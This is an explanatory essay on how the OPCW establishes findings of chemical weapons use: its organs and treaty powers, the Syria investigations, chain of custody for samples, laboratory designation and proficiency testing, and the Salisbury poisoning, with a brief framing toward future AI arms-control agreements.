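# How the OPCW establishes and defends findings of chemical weapons use, and the lessons for AI agreements

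## Who investigates an alleged chemical attack, and what they may decide

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an intergovernmental body in The Hague that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and parties that own such weapons must declare and destroy them. The OPCW (2024) reports that by 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, which totalled 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent.

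An alleged attack is harder to deal with than a declared stockpile. Since 2014 the OPCW has had to work out whether anyone used chlorine, sarin or mustard agent in particular Syrian towns during a civil war. The Syrian government, which was under suspicion, was an OPCW member allied with Russia, and both governments rejected findings against it. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty the first time its inspectors concluded that a party had broken it.

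### The OPCW's three organs

Every member has a seat and one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year and is the organisation's highest authority. Under Article VIII of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Conference first seeks consensus on matters of substance. If it finds none, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

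The Executive Council is smaller, with 41 states that the Conference elects from the world's regions for two-year terms. Substantive decisions require two thirds of all members, so 28 states must vote in favour and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The Technical Secretariat is the OPCW's permanent staff, including its inspectors. Its head, the Director-General, serves a four-year term, renewable once. The staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. When one member state demands an inspection of another, the Secretariat reports the facts after the inspection, and the Council, a body of states, considers whether anyone has broken the treaty.

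### Why chlorine can be a chemical weapon

Whether a chemical is a weapon depends on what people mean to do with it. Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical can count as a weapon even if it is not on the treaty's lists of chemicals for routine inspection, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, which calls this rule the "general purpose criterion".

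Chlorine is lawful in a waterworks, but it is a chemical weapon when someone drops a barrel of it on a village. Traces of chlorine in a street are therefore not enough to establish that an attack took place. An allegation of use raises four questions, and different people have authority over each.

1. Which chemical was present? Chemists answer this, in national laboratories that the Director-General has approved for the purpose.
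2. Did someone use it as a weapon? This falls to the investigating team, which sets the laboratory results beside interviews, medical records and the remains of munitions.
3. Who used it? Some investigators may answer this and others may not. In Syria the task passed from one specialised body to another, with a gap of some months between them.
4. What should states do about it? Only states can decide, in the Council, in the Conference or at the United Nations.

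Article XII sets out a few escalating responses to non-compliance. The Council can ask a member to correct the problem by a set date. If the member fails to do so, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty. Where the damage to the treaty is serious, the Conference can recommend collective measures, and it must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Conference cannot expel a member, because Article VIII rules out depriving a state of membership.

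### The routes in the treaty, and one outside it

Article IX gives every member the right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accuser sends its request to the Director-General and the Council simultaneously, and the Director-General must pass it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all Council members (31 of 41), and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. The accused state may shield secrets that have no bearing on the Convention, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. The International Peace Institute (2017), a think tank that surveyed the OPCW's powers, notes that a challenge inspection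 team investigates whether a state party has used a chemical weapon, so it can reach attribution, a finding that names the user.

Under Article X, a member that believes someone has used chemical weapons against it can ask for assistance, and the Director-General must then open an investigation within 24 hours, without waiting for a vote. The team has 72 hours, which the Director-General can extend by similar periods. It establishes the facts and what help the victim needs, but has no duty to identify the attacker. The Council then votes, by simple majority, on whether to send further help.

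When either kind of request alleges use, the team works under Part XI of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex). Part XI gives inspectors access to every area that the attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. They can take the samples they think necessary, including comparison samples from neighbouring ground, and can interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. They must send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final one within 30 days, and both go to all member states. Paragraph 26 requires them to include in the report anything they come across that might identify the weapon's origin, such as an impurity found in the laboratory. This requirement matters for later disputes about who may name a perpetrator.

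These powers are formally strong, but the International Peace Institute found that, as of November 2017, no investigation of alleged use had taken place under Article IX or Article X.

Technical assistance visits are based on only one clause of Article VIII, under which the Secretariat gives members technical assistance and technical evaluation, including evaluation of chemicals. A member that suspects an attack on its own territory can ask for a team to collect evidence or to confirm evidence that its own authorities hold. Such a visit is best suited to identifying which chemical was present, since the clause provides for that kind of help.

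The UN Secretary-General can also start an investigation when a UN member state reports an attack, under a separate mechanism based on a 1987 General Assembly resolution. This mechanism fills a gap in the Convention. When an allegation concerns a state outside the treaty, or territory that no party to the treaty controls, Part XI requires the OPCW to cooperate closely with the Secretary-General and to lend its resources if he asks for them. Syria was still outside the treaty in August 2013, when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, near Damascus, and a UN mission investigated with OPCW support.

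### Why the Fact-Finding Mission rested on an arrangement with Syria

By the spring of 2014 Syria had joined the Convention, and there were repeated reports of chlorine attacks in the provinces of Hama, Idlib and Rif Damascus. Part XI did not apply automatically, because it covers investigations that begin with a request under Article IX or Article X. Syria would have had to ask for help as a victim, or another member would have had to demand a challenge inspection, and neither happened. On 29 April 2014 the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, announced a Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) on his own initiative.

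In the mission's first report, the OPCW (2014) set out the legal basis for the mission. It started from the Director-General's general authority to uphold the object and purpose of the Convention. Security Council resolution 2118, which had ordered the removal of Syria's chemical weapons, and decisions of the Executive Council reinforced that authority. The Executive Council had also given its general endorsement, and Syria had accepted the mission in an exchange of letters on 1 and 10 May 2014.

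A challenge inspection would have legally obliged the Syrian government to admit the team. That may not have helped much, because every reported attack had taken place where the government said it had no effective control. The team needed a government escort to the last checkpoint and safe passage from armed groups beyond it. Both sides promised in writing to hold their fire on 27 May 2014, when the first convoy set out for the town of Kafr Zita. An explosive device still hit the leading vehicle, and gunmen detained some of the team for a time.

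Syria's consent came with terms, which the OPCW (2015) published the following March. Much of the text follows Part XI, and the clause on access to affected areas, hospitals and refugee camps is nearly identical. The differences are small but mostly favour the government. The team visits sites on mutually agreed dates, and its membership must be "balanced", which Syria had requested. Syria receives a duplicate or a portion of every environmental sample, a useful safeguard for an accused state that wants to run its own tests. The terms contain no equivalent of Part XI's 30-day deadline for the final report. In return, the OPCW got a mission whose presence Syria could hardly call unlawful, even if it later disputed the results.

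The mission's task did not include attributing responsibility for attacks, as the Executive Council recorded when it backed the mission's work in February 2015 (OPCW, 2015). According to the OPCW (2023), the mission had reported on 73 alleged attacks by July 2023 and found use or likely use of chemical weapons in 20 of them: 14 with chlorine, three with sarin and three with mustard agent. It did not reach that conclusion in the other 53, which is evidence against critics' claim that it always finds what it is looking for.

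### The bodies that may name a perpetrator

The UN Security Council created the first body set up specifically to name the users of chemical weapons in Syria. In Resolution 2235 of 7 August 2015, it asked the Secretary-General to plan a joint UN-OPCW body that would identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the individuals, groups or governments behind chemical attacks (Al-Bab, *Syria and chemical weapons*). This became the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM). The JIM could investigate only incidents that the FFM had already found to involve, or likely involve, a chemical weapon, so a mistaken FFM finding could lead to a false accusation.

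Any permanent member can veto a Security Council mandate. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the JIM's renewal after it had held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, as the disarmament blog The Trench recounts. For some months afterwards, no specialised chemical weapons body had the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

Member states then gave the task to the OPCW itself, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted to have the Secretariat identify perpetrators, and the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in 2019. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the team takes cases in which the Secretariat has found use or likely use and on which the JIM issued no report, and it reports all information "potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical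 weapons". That phrase stays close to paragraph 26 of Part XI, although looking for a culprit is a rather different job from reporting an impurity that points to a weapon's origin. The IIT cannot punish anyone. It reports to states, and the Secretariat also preserves its information for a UN mechanism that helps prepare prosecutions.

Since June 2025 an Office of Special Missions inside the Secretariat has carried out the mandates of both the FFM and the IIT, so one office now handles fact-finding and attribution, which the OPCW had kept in separate teams. Its inspectors also work with a different Syrian government, which told them around the start of 2026 that it was willing to help with access to witnesses and physical evidence.

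### "Reasonable grounds to believe"

The FFM and the IIT use a standard of proof called "reasonable grounds to believe", which is met when the reliable information, taken together, would lead a sensible and careful person to believe that something happened. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require to convict. The FFM's early wording was less settled. The Council described its findings on three villages in 2014 as made "with a high degree of confidence", while the OPCW (2015), reporting on attacks in Idlib, wrote that several incidents "likely involved" a toxic chemical. An allegation can also fail to meet the standard. In February 2024 the OPCW (2024) announced that the FFM had found no reasonable grounds to determine that chemical weapons were used in Al-Yarmouk, a district of Damascus, in an incident that the Syrian government itself had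 reported. Such a finding leaves the allegation unproven but does not show it to be false.

### From Ghouta to the fall of the Assad government

- 21 August 2013: sarin attack on Ghouta.
- 14 September 2013: Syria accedes to the Convention, which enters into force for it on 14 October.
- 27 September 2013: the Executive Council and the Security Council order the elimination of Syria's chemical weapons.
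- 29 April 2014: the Director-General announces the FFM.
- 7 August 2015: the Security Council adopts resolution 2235, which leads to the JIM.
- 4 April 2017: sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun.
- November 2017: the JIM's mandate ends.
- 7 April 2018: attack on Douma, near Damascus.
- 27 June 2018: the Conference decides on the body that becomes the IIT.
- March 2019: the FFM issues its final report on Douma.
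- April 2020: the IIT issues its first report.
- 21 April 2021: the Conference suspends some of Syria's rights, including its vote.
- January 2023: the IIT reports on Douma.
- December 2024: the government of Bashar al-Assad falls.

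## Taking samples and keeping the chain of custody

A chemist in an outside laboratory can identify the contents of a vial but cannot tell whether they came from the street where people fell ill. Investigators show this through the chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held a piece of evidence, where, when and under which seal. A government that dislikes a result can claim that someone swapped the sample, that dirty equipment or careless handling contaminated it, or that it was mislabelled. The OPCW's procedure creates records that others can use to check such claims.

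### Collecting the soil

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* (Part II of the Verification Annex), representatives of the inspected state or facility take samples in front of the inspectors, unless both sides have agreed in advance that the team may do so. A government suspected of an attack could exploit this rule by taking soil only from clean ground. Part XI of the Annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, closes this loophole by giving the team its own right to collect samples, which takes precedence in cases of alleged use. In Douma, the FFM took its environmental samples itself, with its own equipment, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019).

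The inspected state may examine the team's equipment at the point of entry and reject anything that does not match its approved description or lacks authenticating documents. This makes it harder to bring in a doctored sample jar, though it does not show that a jar is clean.

Inspectors who sample soil beside a munition also need comparison soil from nearby, because a chemical found beside the munition means little if the whole district contains it. The OPCW (2024) reported on a case in Ukraine in which a grenade had fallen into a trench near the village of Illinka. Before the OPCW team arrived, Ukrainian investigators had taken soil from a dark splatter beside the grenade, and more soil from the same trench about 10 metres away. Two outside laboratories found the riot control agent CS, a tear gas, in the splatter. One of them also found CS in the distant soil, at a very low concentration.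 Similar amounts in both samples would have suggested widespread contamination or dirty tools. A trace in the distant soil is harder to interpret, because the gas could have drifted along the trench or someone could have carried residue on a glove.

The inspected state has the right to observe everything the team does. Under Part II, its representatives take photographs at the inspectors' request and each side keeps a copy of every picture, so if one side later alters a picture, the other can contradict it with its own copy. In Douma, the team sealed its samples and recorded the work in photographs and video while Syrian representatives watched.

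Inspectors also start a collection form for each sample. The OPCW's *Investigative Science and Technology* (2019), the final report of a working group of scientific advisers, lists what custody records must show: what the item is, when and how investigators obtained it, who has handled it and why, and where it has been. Each item needs a unique number, which investigators place beside it on the ground and record in photographs, notes or sketches. If someone later mixes up two jars, the photograph and the form should reveal the mistake. A tamper-evident seal then protects the jar against a swap, and recording the seal's number on the form makes it harder for an intruder to break the seal and fit a new one unnoticed.

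Before leaving, the team gives the inspected state a list of the samples it is taking away. The state's representative countersigns the document, which shows only that he has taken note of its contents. The signature is still of some use, because a government that later claims a sample was added has to explain why that sample is on the list.

### Dividing the sample

An explanatory paper from the OPCW Laboratory gives 250 grams as the usual quantity of soil and describes dividing a sample into eight portions, each about 31 grams if they are equal. The inspected state receives one portion, the inspectors use two for analysis on site, and they set aside five in case the Director-General approves analysis elsewhere. The treaty requires at least two outside laboratories for that work. If two laboratories receive one portion each, three remain in reserve.

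Teams do not always divide samples in the field. The OPCW Laboratory divided the Illinka soil in the Netherlands, after mixing each sample to make it uniform. Droplets of a chemical land unevenly, so without mixing, one portion might contain the chemical and another none, and two competent laboratories would disagree even if nobody had tampered with the samples.

Paragraph 54 of Part II entitles the inspected state to keep portions of all samples, or to take duplicates, and to be present during on-site analysis. This protects the finding as well as the accused state. Suppose a government claims that inspectors added sarin to the soil after leaving the country. It can test its own portion, which left the inspectors' hands before the alleged tampering. If that portion also contains sarin, the claim fails. If it doesn't, the government has a concrete discrepancy to show, and the OPCW can send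 a reserve portion to another laboratory. To make the portions match, a dishonest inspector would have to contaminate the sample before it was divided, in front of the state's own observers.

Splitting samples with the government gives only limited protection. A government could swap its portion after the inspectors have gone, so a clean result from its own laboratory proves little by itself. Chemicals also break down. The laboratories that tested the Illinka samples found compounds related to CS as well as CS itself, and a government that waits a year before testing may find less than the inspectors did. Contamination already in the ground would be in every portion.

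Syrian representatives watched the FFM collect environmental samples in Douma, and the FFM gave the Syrian authorities fractions of those samples. The OPCW's *Response of the Technical Secretariat to Note Verbale No. 9* (2019) quotes one of Syria's complaints about the final report, which was that the mission had collected biomedical samples without the knowledge of Syrian experts or coordination with them. That complaint was not about the environmental samples.

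### From the site to the laboratory door

Paragraph 56 of Part II gives one official, the Director-General, "primary responsibility for the security, integrity and preservation of samples". The Director-General must set strict rules for collecting, handling, transporting and analysing samples, certify the laboratories, oversee their standards and choose which ones work on each case.

Under paragraph 57, the Secretariat must account for the samples, and laboratories return whatever they do not use. A laboratory that received 31 grams of soil and used 10 would return 21 and would have to explain any shortfall. If nobody could take a duplicate sample, Part XI also lets the inspected state ask for what remains after outside analysis.

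The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) logs a trial run that used an organic liquid instead of soil. On 25 January 2003 the team leader divided the sample in Singapore, sealed the portions and packed them into a transport container. The Director-General had approved the shipment the day before and invoked a special provision of the air transport rules. Airlines and individual pilots may still refuse such cargo. No available carrier flew to the Netherlands, so the container travelled by cargo plane to Luxembourg, and a member of the Secretariat escorted it by road to the OPCW Laboratory in Rijswijk. It arrived at half past midnight on 30 January and was kept in a secure archive for the rest of the night.

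Fibre-optic seals protect the sample container in transit. The escort keeps the documents, so the courier needs no access to the contents. The treaty makes samples carried by inspectors inviolable, including in transit through other member states. This should prevent customs officers from opening the container.

In the morning the staff unpacked five vials and checked their seals and weights. An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the vial on the way, and a matching weight is evidence that nothing leaked and nobody removed anything. Neither check could reveal a swap made before the team leader applied the seals, so observers and photographs at the site are necessary.

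The OPCW Laboratory sent one vial to each of three outside laboratories and kept the other two in its archive. With each vial it packed a control sample, which contained a known chemical, and a blank, which contained nothing relevant. Staff had learned by secure telephone what the authentic sample looked like, and made the controls and blanks indistinguishable from it. An outside laboratory that contaminated its own work would probably find something in the blank, and one that wanted to falsify a result would not know which vial to falsify. Five days after dispatch, the OPCW Laboratory retested a control sample and a blank of its own so that it could detect any change in the meantime.

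The last leg was the least predictable. Bad weather held the container for the British laboratory overnight in the port of Harwich. The one for the laboratory in California waited three days for airport clearance and arrived on 7 February, eight days after the sample had reached Rijswijk.

The OPCW also concluded from the exercise that the Rijswijk building would need guards around the clock whenever it held authentic samples, and that the outside laboratories still had to sign secrecy agreements. It recommended using unmarked sets of authentic samples, control samples and blanks in the graded proficiency tests that laboratories must pass. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* now lists chain of custody among the skills these tests cover.

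In the Douma investigation, Syria had observers present when the team sealed the sample containers, and a Syrian representative was present when laboratory staff in the Netherlands unpacked and divided the samples. Syria would therefore find it difficult to allege a swap in transit unless it could point to a damaged seal or a discrepancy in the records.

### Photographs, video and the site itself

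Digital files need their own chain of custody. At Illinka, the OPCW team compared the files' metadata, such as the date, location and type of camera, with Ukraine's written records. Its report stated that such data identify these facts "with certainty", which is too strong because people can edit metadata. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), on another incident, near the Ukrainian village of Mariivka, uses almost the same sentence but omits "with certainty".

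The Mariivka case shows better ways to protect a recording. Ukraine supplied custody forms for memory cards and lists of hash values. A hash value is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. If the codes match, the file has almost certainly not changed since someone first calculated its code. Matching codes do not show that the scene was genuine in the first place. Ukrainian investigators filmed the sampling with several devices at once, which helps to show this because a forger would have to make every recording agree. The OPCW team compared the recordings with one another and with witness statements. It also filmed messages on witnesses' phones to check when people had reported the incident, and logged by file name the hundreds of photographs it took in its own laboratory.

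The working group on investigative science met five times between February 2018 and November 2019, after the investigations in Syria had taken the OPCW well beyond routine inspections, and made 36 recommendations. It advised the Secretariat to revise its custody procedures with a forensic expert and to consider electronic tags that travel with a sample and record its handling. It also suggested distributed ledgers, which are shared records that participants can add to but not delete from. A ledger would make it hard to alter a sample's recorded history, but it would not correct a false first entry.

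The group wanted investigators to preserve original digital evidence rather than a copy, even an exact one. It recommended restricting access to the site and recording it in three dimensions with laser scanners or overlapping photographs. Experts could then keep examining the scene after the team left, and compare it with later images to see what had changed. The group also proposed having anonymous outside reviewers check an investigation's technical findings.

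Practice at Mariivka follows part of this advice. But Ukraine supplied the hash lists, so they are evidence of what a well-prepared government now gives the OPCW, not of a rule for the OPCW's own teams. Ukraine also supplied two-page custody forms for the seven physical samples, with no electronic tracking data.

### What a gap looks like

OPCW reports rarely discuss gaps in custody under a separate heading, so a reader can miss them. The Douma report says that the team applied its procedures to samples handed over by witnesses "from the moment of receipt". The OPCW thereby concedes that it cannot vouch for anything earlier. Its interim report (OPCW, 2018) had similarly distinguished the samples that the team collected in front of Syrian representatives from those that it gathered or received in an unnamed neighbouring country.

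In Ukraine's photographs from Mariivka, the OPCW team noticed an object resembling a fuse system near one of the two grenades. Nobody had collected it, which the report mentions in a single line. Without the object, experts can say less about how that grenade worked, but the laboratory results for its contents are unaffected.

Errors in the written record can be as damaging as a broken seal. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) corrected a report, issued five weeks before, on an earlier incident at the same observation post. The OPCW had first written that one laboratory found a breakdown product of CS in a soil sample, and it corrected this to CS itself. It printed both wordings side by side. A hostile reader can cite the correction as proof of carelessness, but would have had a much stronger argument if the OPCW had changed the text silently.

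The harm done by a real break in the chain of custody depends on whether it happened before or after the sample was divided. If one laboratory receives its portion with a damaged seal, the result from that portion is open to challenge, but the other laboratory's portion, the reserve in the archive and the inspected state's own share are unaffected, and the OPCW can send a replacement. A break before the division is more serious because it affects every portion. Chemists can still establish what was in the sample when it reached them, but investigators then need other evidence, such as dated video or independent witnesses, to connect it to the place and time of the attack.

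Even a perfect chain of custody covers a sample only from the moment an inspector collects it. The FFM first reached a site in Douma on 21 April 2018, two weeks after the alleged attack. In one building it could not enter some of the apartments it wanted to see because they were locked, and the Syrian representatives said they had no authority to force the doors. The laboratory results support the mission's conclusion that objects at two locations had been in contact with reactive chlorine, but the custody records cannot show whether anyone moved or altered those objects in the two weeks before the team arrived.

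## Choosing the laboratories and comparing their results

The OPCW's own laboratory divides and packs the samples, but an investigation relies on analysis by outside laboratories. These designated laboratories are national institutions that the Director-General has approved to analyse authentic samples, meaning material from a real inspection or investigation. Many belong to a defence ministry, so a government that dislikes a result can question the chemists' skill or their honesty. Accreditation and regular tests give evidence of skill, while the main protection against dishonesty is to include disguised control samples and have at least two laboratories work separately.

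### How a laboratory gains and loses designation

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions for designation. A laboratory needs a quality system that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and accreditation from a recognised body specifically for chemical warfare agents and related compounds. It must have entered at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, in which laboratories identify chemicals the organiser has added to samples. In its three most recent tests, it must have earned three A's, or two A's and a B.

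The OPCW holds two of these tests a year for environmental samples and publishes the grades by name. These were some of the records in March 2026:

| Laboratory | Last three grades | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Porton Down, United Kingdom | B, A, A | Yes |
| CBRN Area Control Centre, Poland | A, A, C | No |
| CBRN defence research centre, Romania | D, C, B | No |
| Defense Chemical Research Laboratory, Iran | A, A, A | Yes |
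| Both Russian laboratories | A, A, A | Yes |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

Porton Down, the British defence laboratory near Salisbury, passes with one B, and the order of the grades makes no difference. The Polish laboratory had two A's before it received a C in the 57th test, in 2025. It found all seven chemicals in the 58th test but received no score because it was a trial participant. The C will stay among its last three grades until it has taken three more scored tests.

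A designated laboratory that performs badly may lose its status or have it temporarily suspended. Either way, the Director-General stops sending it authentic samples, although it can still do other work for the OPCW. Four laboratories on the March 2026 list had grades below the standard: those in Poland and Romania, one in Japan and one of the two in India. The OPCW reported that four laboratories were suspended.

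Some of the A's do not come from analysing samples, because laboratories that help to run a test can receive an A for that work. Porton Down prepared the samples for the 56th test, according to the OPCW (2025). If this explains its middle grade, only two of the three grades behind its designation show how well it identifies unknown chemicals. Preparing samples also takes skill, and WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes months of quality checks before the samples went out. But doing this well does not show that a laboratory can find a trace of sarin in an unfamiliar soil sample.

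The rules also exempt some laboratories from yearly testing, under guidelines that the Conference adopted in 2015. This is probably why laboratories in Belgium, France and Germany have an A for the 58th test even though they are not listed among its participants.

### What the tests measure

In the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, the samples contained seven chemicals that laboratories had to find. They included thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard agent breaks down, and diisopropyl methylphosphonate, a by-product of sarin manufacture. Laboratories earned an A for identifying all seven with enough data to support each identification, a B for identifying six, a C for four or five, and a D for three or fewer. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026).

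The Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received a D because it had not supplied enough data for any of them. Regular participants missed 28 marks in total, 23 for chemicals they had named correctly but not adequately documented and five for chemicals they had failed to report. The published comments mention no false positives. A laboratory's grade therefore depends heavily on whether it can prove its answer to a sceptical reader, and the OPCW must be able to do the same when a government rejects a finding.

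Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take part in the next test.

Laboratories from different countries take turns helping to run the tests, so rival states grade one another. South Korea prepared the samples for the 58th test and Spain evaluated the answers. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes an earlier round in which a Chinese military laboratory graded 22 laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore in California, and 19 of them received an A. This makes it hard to claim that Western laboratories just give each other good marks. However, the tests only show how well a laboratory performs when its staff know someone is grading them, and their routine work may be less careful.

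Laboratories need a separate designation to analyse blood, urine and tissue. The OPCW says this is because the work requires more sensitive instruments and expertise in biological material. To keep the designation, laboratories must pass a biomedical test every calendar year (OPCW, 2025). For the 2026 test, the OPCW chose Porton Down to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025).

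### Who belongs to the network

The OPCW's network of designated laboratories for environmental samples grew from 24 laboratories in 21 states in April 2022 (OPCW, 2022) to 30 in 25 states by August 2024 (OPCW, 2024). In March 2026 it had 29 laboratories in 24 states, including four laboratories that were suspended.

China and Russia each have two laboratories on the list and Iran has one, and all five had received only A grades. Russia therefore has chemists whose competence the OPCW has certified, and they could examine a portion of a disputed sample or find technical flaws in a report. Syria has no designated laboratory, so its government would have to ask another country for a certified analysis of its own portion.

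Fourteen of the 29 laboratories are in NATO countries, and none are in Africa. The Director-General can choose a politically mixed pair for any case, but the conditions for designation do not require it.

### Blanks and control samples

A laboratory receives coded vials and does not know which holds the control sample or the blank, as in the 2003 trial run from Singapore. According to a presentation hosted by AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency, participants in proficiency tests also receive both, and the blank is material similar to the sample, such as soil.

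The extra vials help the OPCW interpret both positive and negative results. If a laboratory missed the chemical in the control vial, its method may be too insensitive, so its failure to find sarin in the authentic sample would be weak evidence that sarin was absent. Neither vial can reveal contamination that entered the soil in the field.

### Identifying a chemical in more than one way

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, described its methods in detail after the OPCW designated it in 2003. Its chemists had 15 days from receiving test samples to submitting a report. They began by screening for elements that can indicate a chemical agent, such as the phosphorus and fluorine in sarin or the arsenic in lewisite, a blister agent. Sometimes they had to remove other substances first. In one test, dirty diesel oil hid a trace of a chemical used to make a warfare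 agent.

The main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph vaporises a few millionths of a litre of the sample and sends the vapour through a coated column, where different molecules travel at different speeds and so separate. The spectrometer then turns the molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Chemists compare the resulting pattern with a library of known chemicals.

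A match in the library can be wrong, because different compounds can have the same mass and contain the same elements. So the OPCW requires identification by at least two different techniques, and Livermore aimed for three or four. Its chemists also took a reference sample of the suspected compound from their stock, or made a tiny amount, and ran it through the same instruments to see whether the readings were identical.

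Test organisers try to catch out laboratories that skip these steps. Livermore's chemists once found a compound that had roughly the mass of a known nerve agent and, like the nerve agent VX, contained sulphur, phosphorus and nitrogen. They had to make several candidate compounds and examine the molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals how atoms are connected, to establish that it was harmless for the purposes of the treaty. Another designated laboratory had created it as a decoy, and Livermore would have failed the test if it had reported a nerve agent.

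A real case from the Syrian war shows how separate methods can converge. After the sarin attack of August 2013, two designated laboratories examined tissue from a woman who had died. García López (2025), in *Identifying Chemical Warfare Agents Through Analytical Chemistry*, summarises the results that Harald John and colleagues at a German military institute published in 2018. They found evidence of sarin by five methods:

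- They detected a breakdown product that forms when sarin reacts with water.
- They used fluoride to release sarin that had bound to proteins, and detected the agent itself.
- They found the remains of sarin attached to a fragment of butyrylcholinesterase, an enzyme in the blood.
- They found sarin attached to an amino acid from albumin, another blood protein.
- They detected diisopropyl methylphosphonate, the by-product of sarin manufacture that also appeared in the 58th proficiency test.

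A laboratory might misread one of these signals, but it is much less likely to misread five in ways that all indicate sarin. The traces on proteins are especially useful to investigators who arrive late, because sarin breaks down quickly, while the traces usually remain detectable for up to several weeks after poisoning.

García López calls the evidence "irrefutable", which is fair for the chemistry, but all five methods depended on tissue from one body. Sarin can also bind to blood proteins in a test tube, so the results alone could not rule out tampering before the tissue reached the laboratories. To address that possibility, investigators need records of how they obtained the tissue.

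### Comparing two reports

The treaty requires at least two laboratories whenever samples are analysed off site, and the OPCW sometimes uses more. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, one pair of laboratories analysed samples from one group of victims and another pair analysed samples from seven people in hospital. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Director-General Shares Incontrovertible Laboratory Results Concluding Exposure to Sarin* (2017) reports that all four found signs of exposure to sarin or a similar substance. Agreement within each pair is a check on the laboratories, but agreement between the pairs is more informative because the samples came from different people, and a mistake with one victim's blood would not explain the result from another's.

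The laboratories send their reports to the Secretariat, which compares the findings and compiles them for its own report. Two competent laboratories may get different results because one instrument detects a trace that another misses, or because the chemical has broken down further by the time the second laboratory tests its sample. At Illinka, only one laboratory found CS in the more distant soil. The OPCW published both results, so readers can see that the laboratories disagreed about a faint trace and that this did not affect the main finding.

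A disagreement about the main finding would be more serious, and the Verification Annex has no rule for breaking a tie. The sensible first step is to check the controls and blanks, since a laboratory that got those wrong probably made the error. The Secretariat can also examine the instrument data and send a reserve portion of the sample to a third laboratory. A majority vote among laboratories would be a poor way to decide, because two laboratories might lack the sensitivity to detect a trace that a third had proved was present by two techniques.

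### How much a second laboratory helps

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the site is clean and each laboratory wrongly reports a warfare agent in 1 case in 100, independently of the other. Suppose also that in 1 case in 200, contamination enters the sample before it is divided, and every laboratory then detects it.

With one laboratory, the chance of a false positive is:

1 − (0.995 × 0.99) = 0.01495, or about 1.5%

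If the OPCW accepts a finding only when two laboratories agree, both must err, or the contamination must have come first:

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0050995, or about 0.51%

The second laboratory removes about two thirds of the risk. Contamination before the sample is divided accounts for 98% of what remains, so a third laboratory would barely lower the total, to 0.50%, while halving the risk of contamination in the field would lower it to 0.26%. On these assumptions, once the OPCW has two good laboratories, it would reduce the risk far more by improving custody than by adding laboratories.

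The result also depends on the laboratories' independence. If both rely on the same faulty entry in a spectral library, they may make the same mistake. If one laboratory's error has a 1 in 10 chance of being repeated by the other, the total risk rises to about 0.60%. Different methods and separate teams make shared errors less likely, which is one reason to choose laboratories that use different equipment as well as ones under different governments.

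Requiring two laboratories to agree makes the OPCW more likely to miss a real attack. If each laboratory failed to prove the presence of a real agent in 5% of cases, at least one of the two would fail in almost 10%. Laboratories lost many marks for insufficient data in the 58th test, which suggests that the risk of missing an attack deserves as much attention as the risk of a false positive.

### Salisbury and the BZ claim

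On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and said the poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Russia denied involvement.

Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), the task was to identify the chemical by analysing samples that the OPCW's own team collected. The team had no mandate to name the poisoner. The OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018) emphasises that the team was independent of the British police investigation. Four designated laboratories analysed the samples, and on 12 April the Secretariat issued a report confirming Britain's identification of the chemical. The report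 went to Britain and, at Britain's request, to every other member state, while the public received a summary.

The next day, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park beside its headquarters. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* adds that Fernando Arias, who later became Director-General, said this was not the first attempt to target the organisation.

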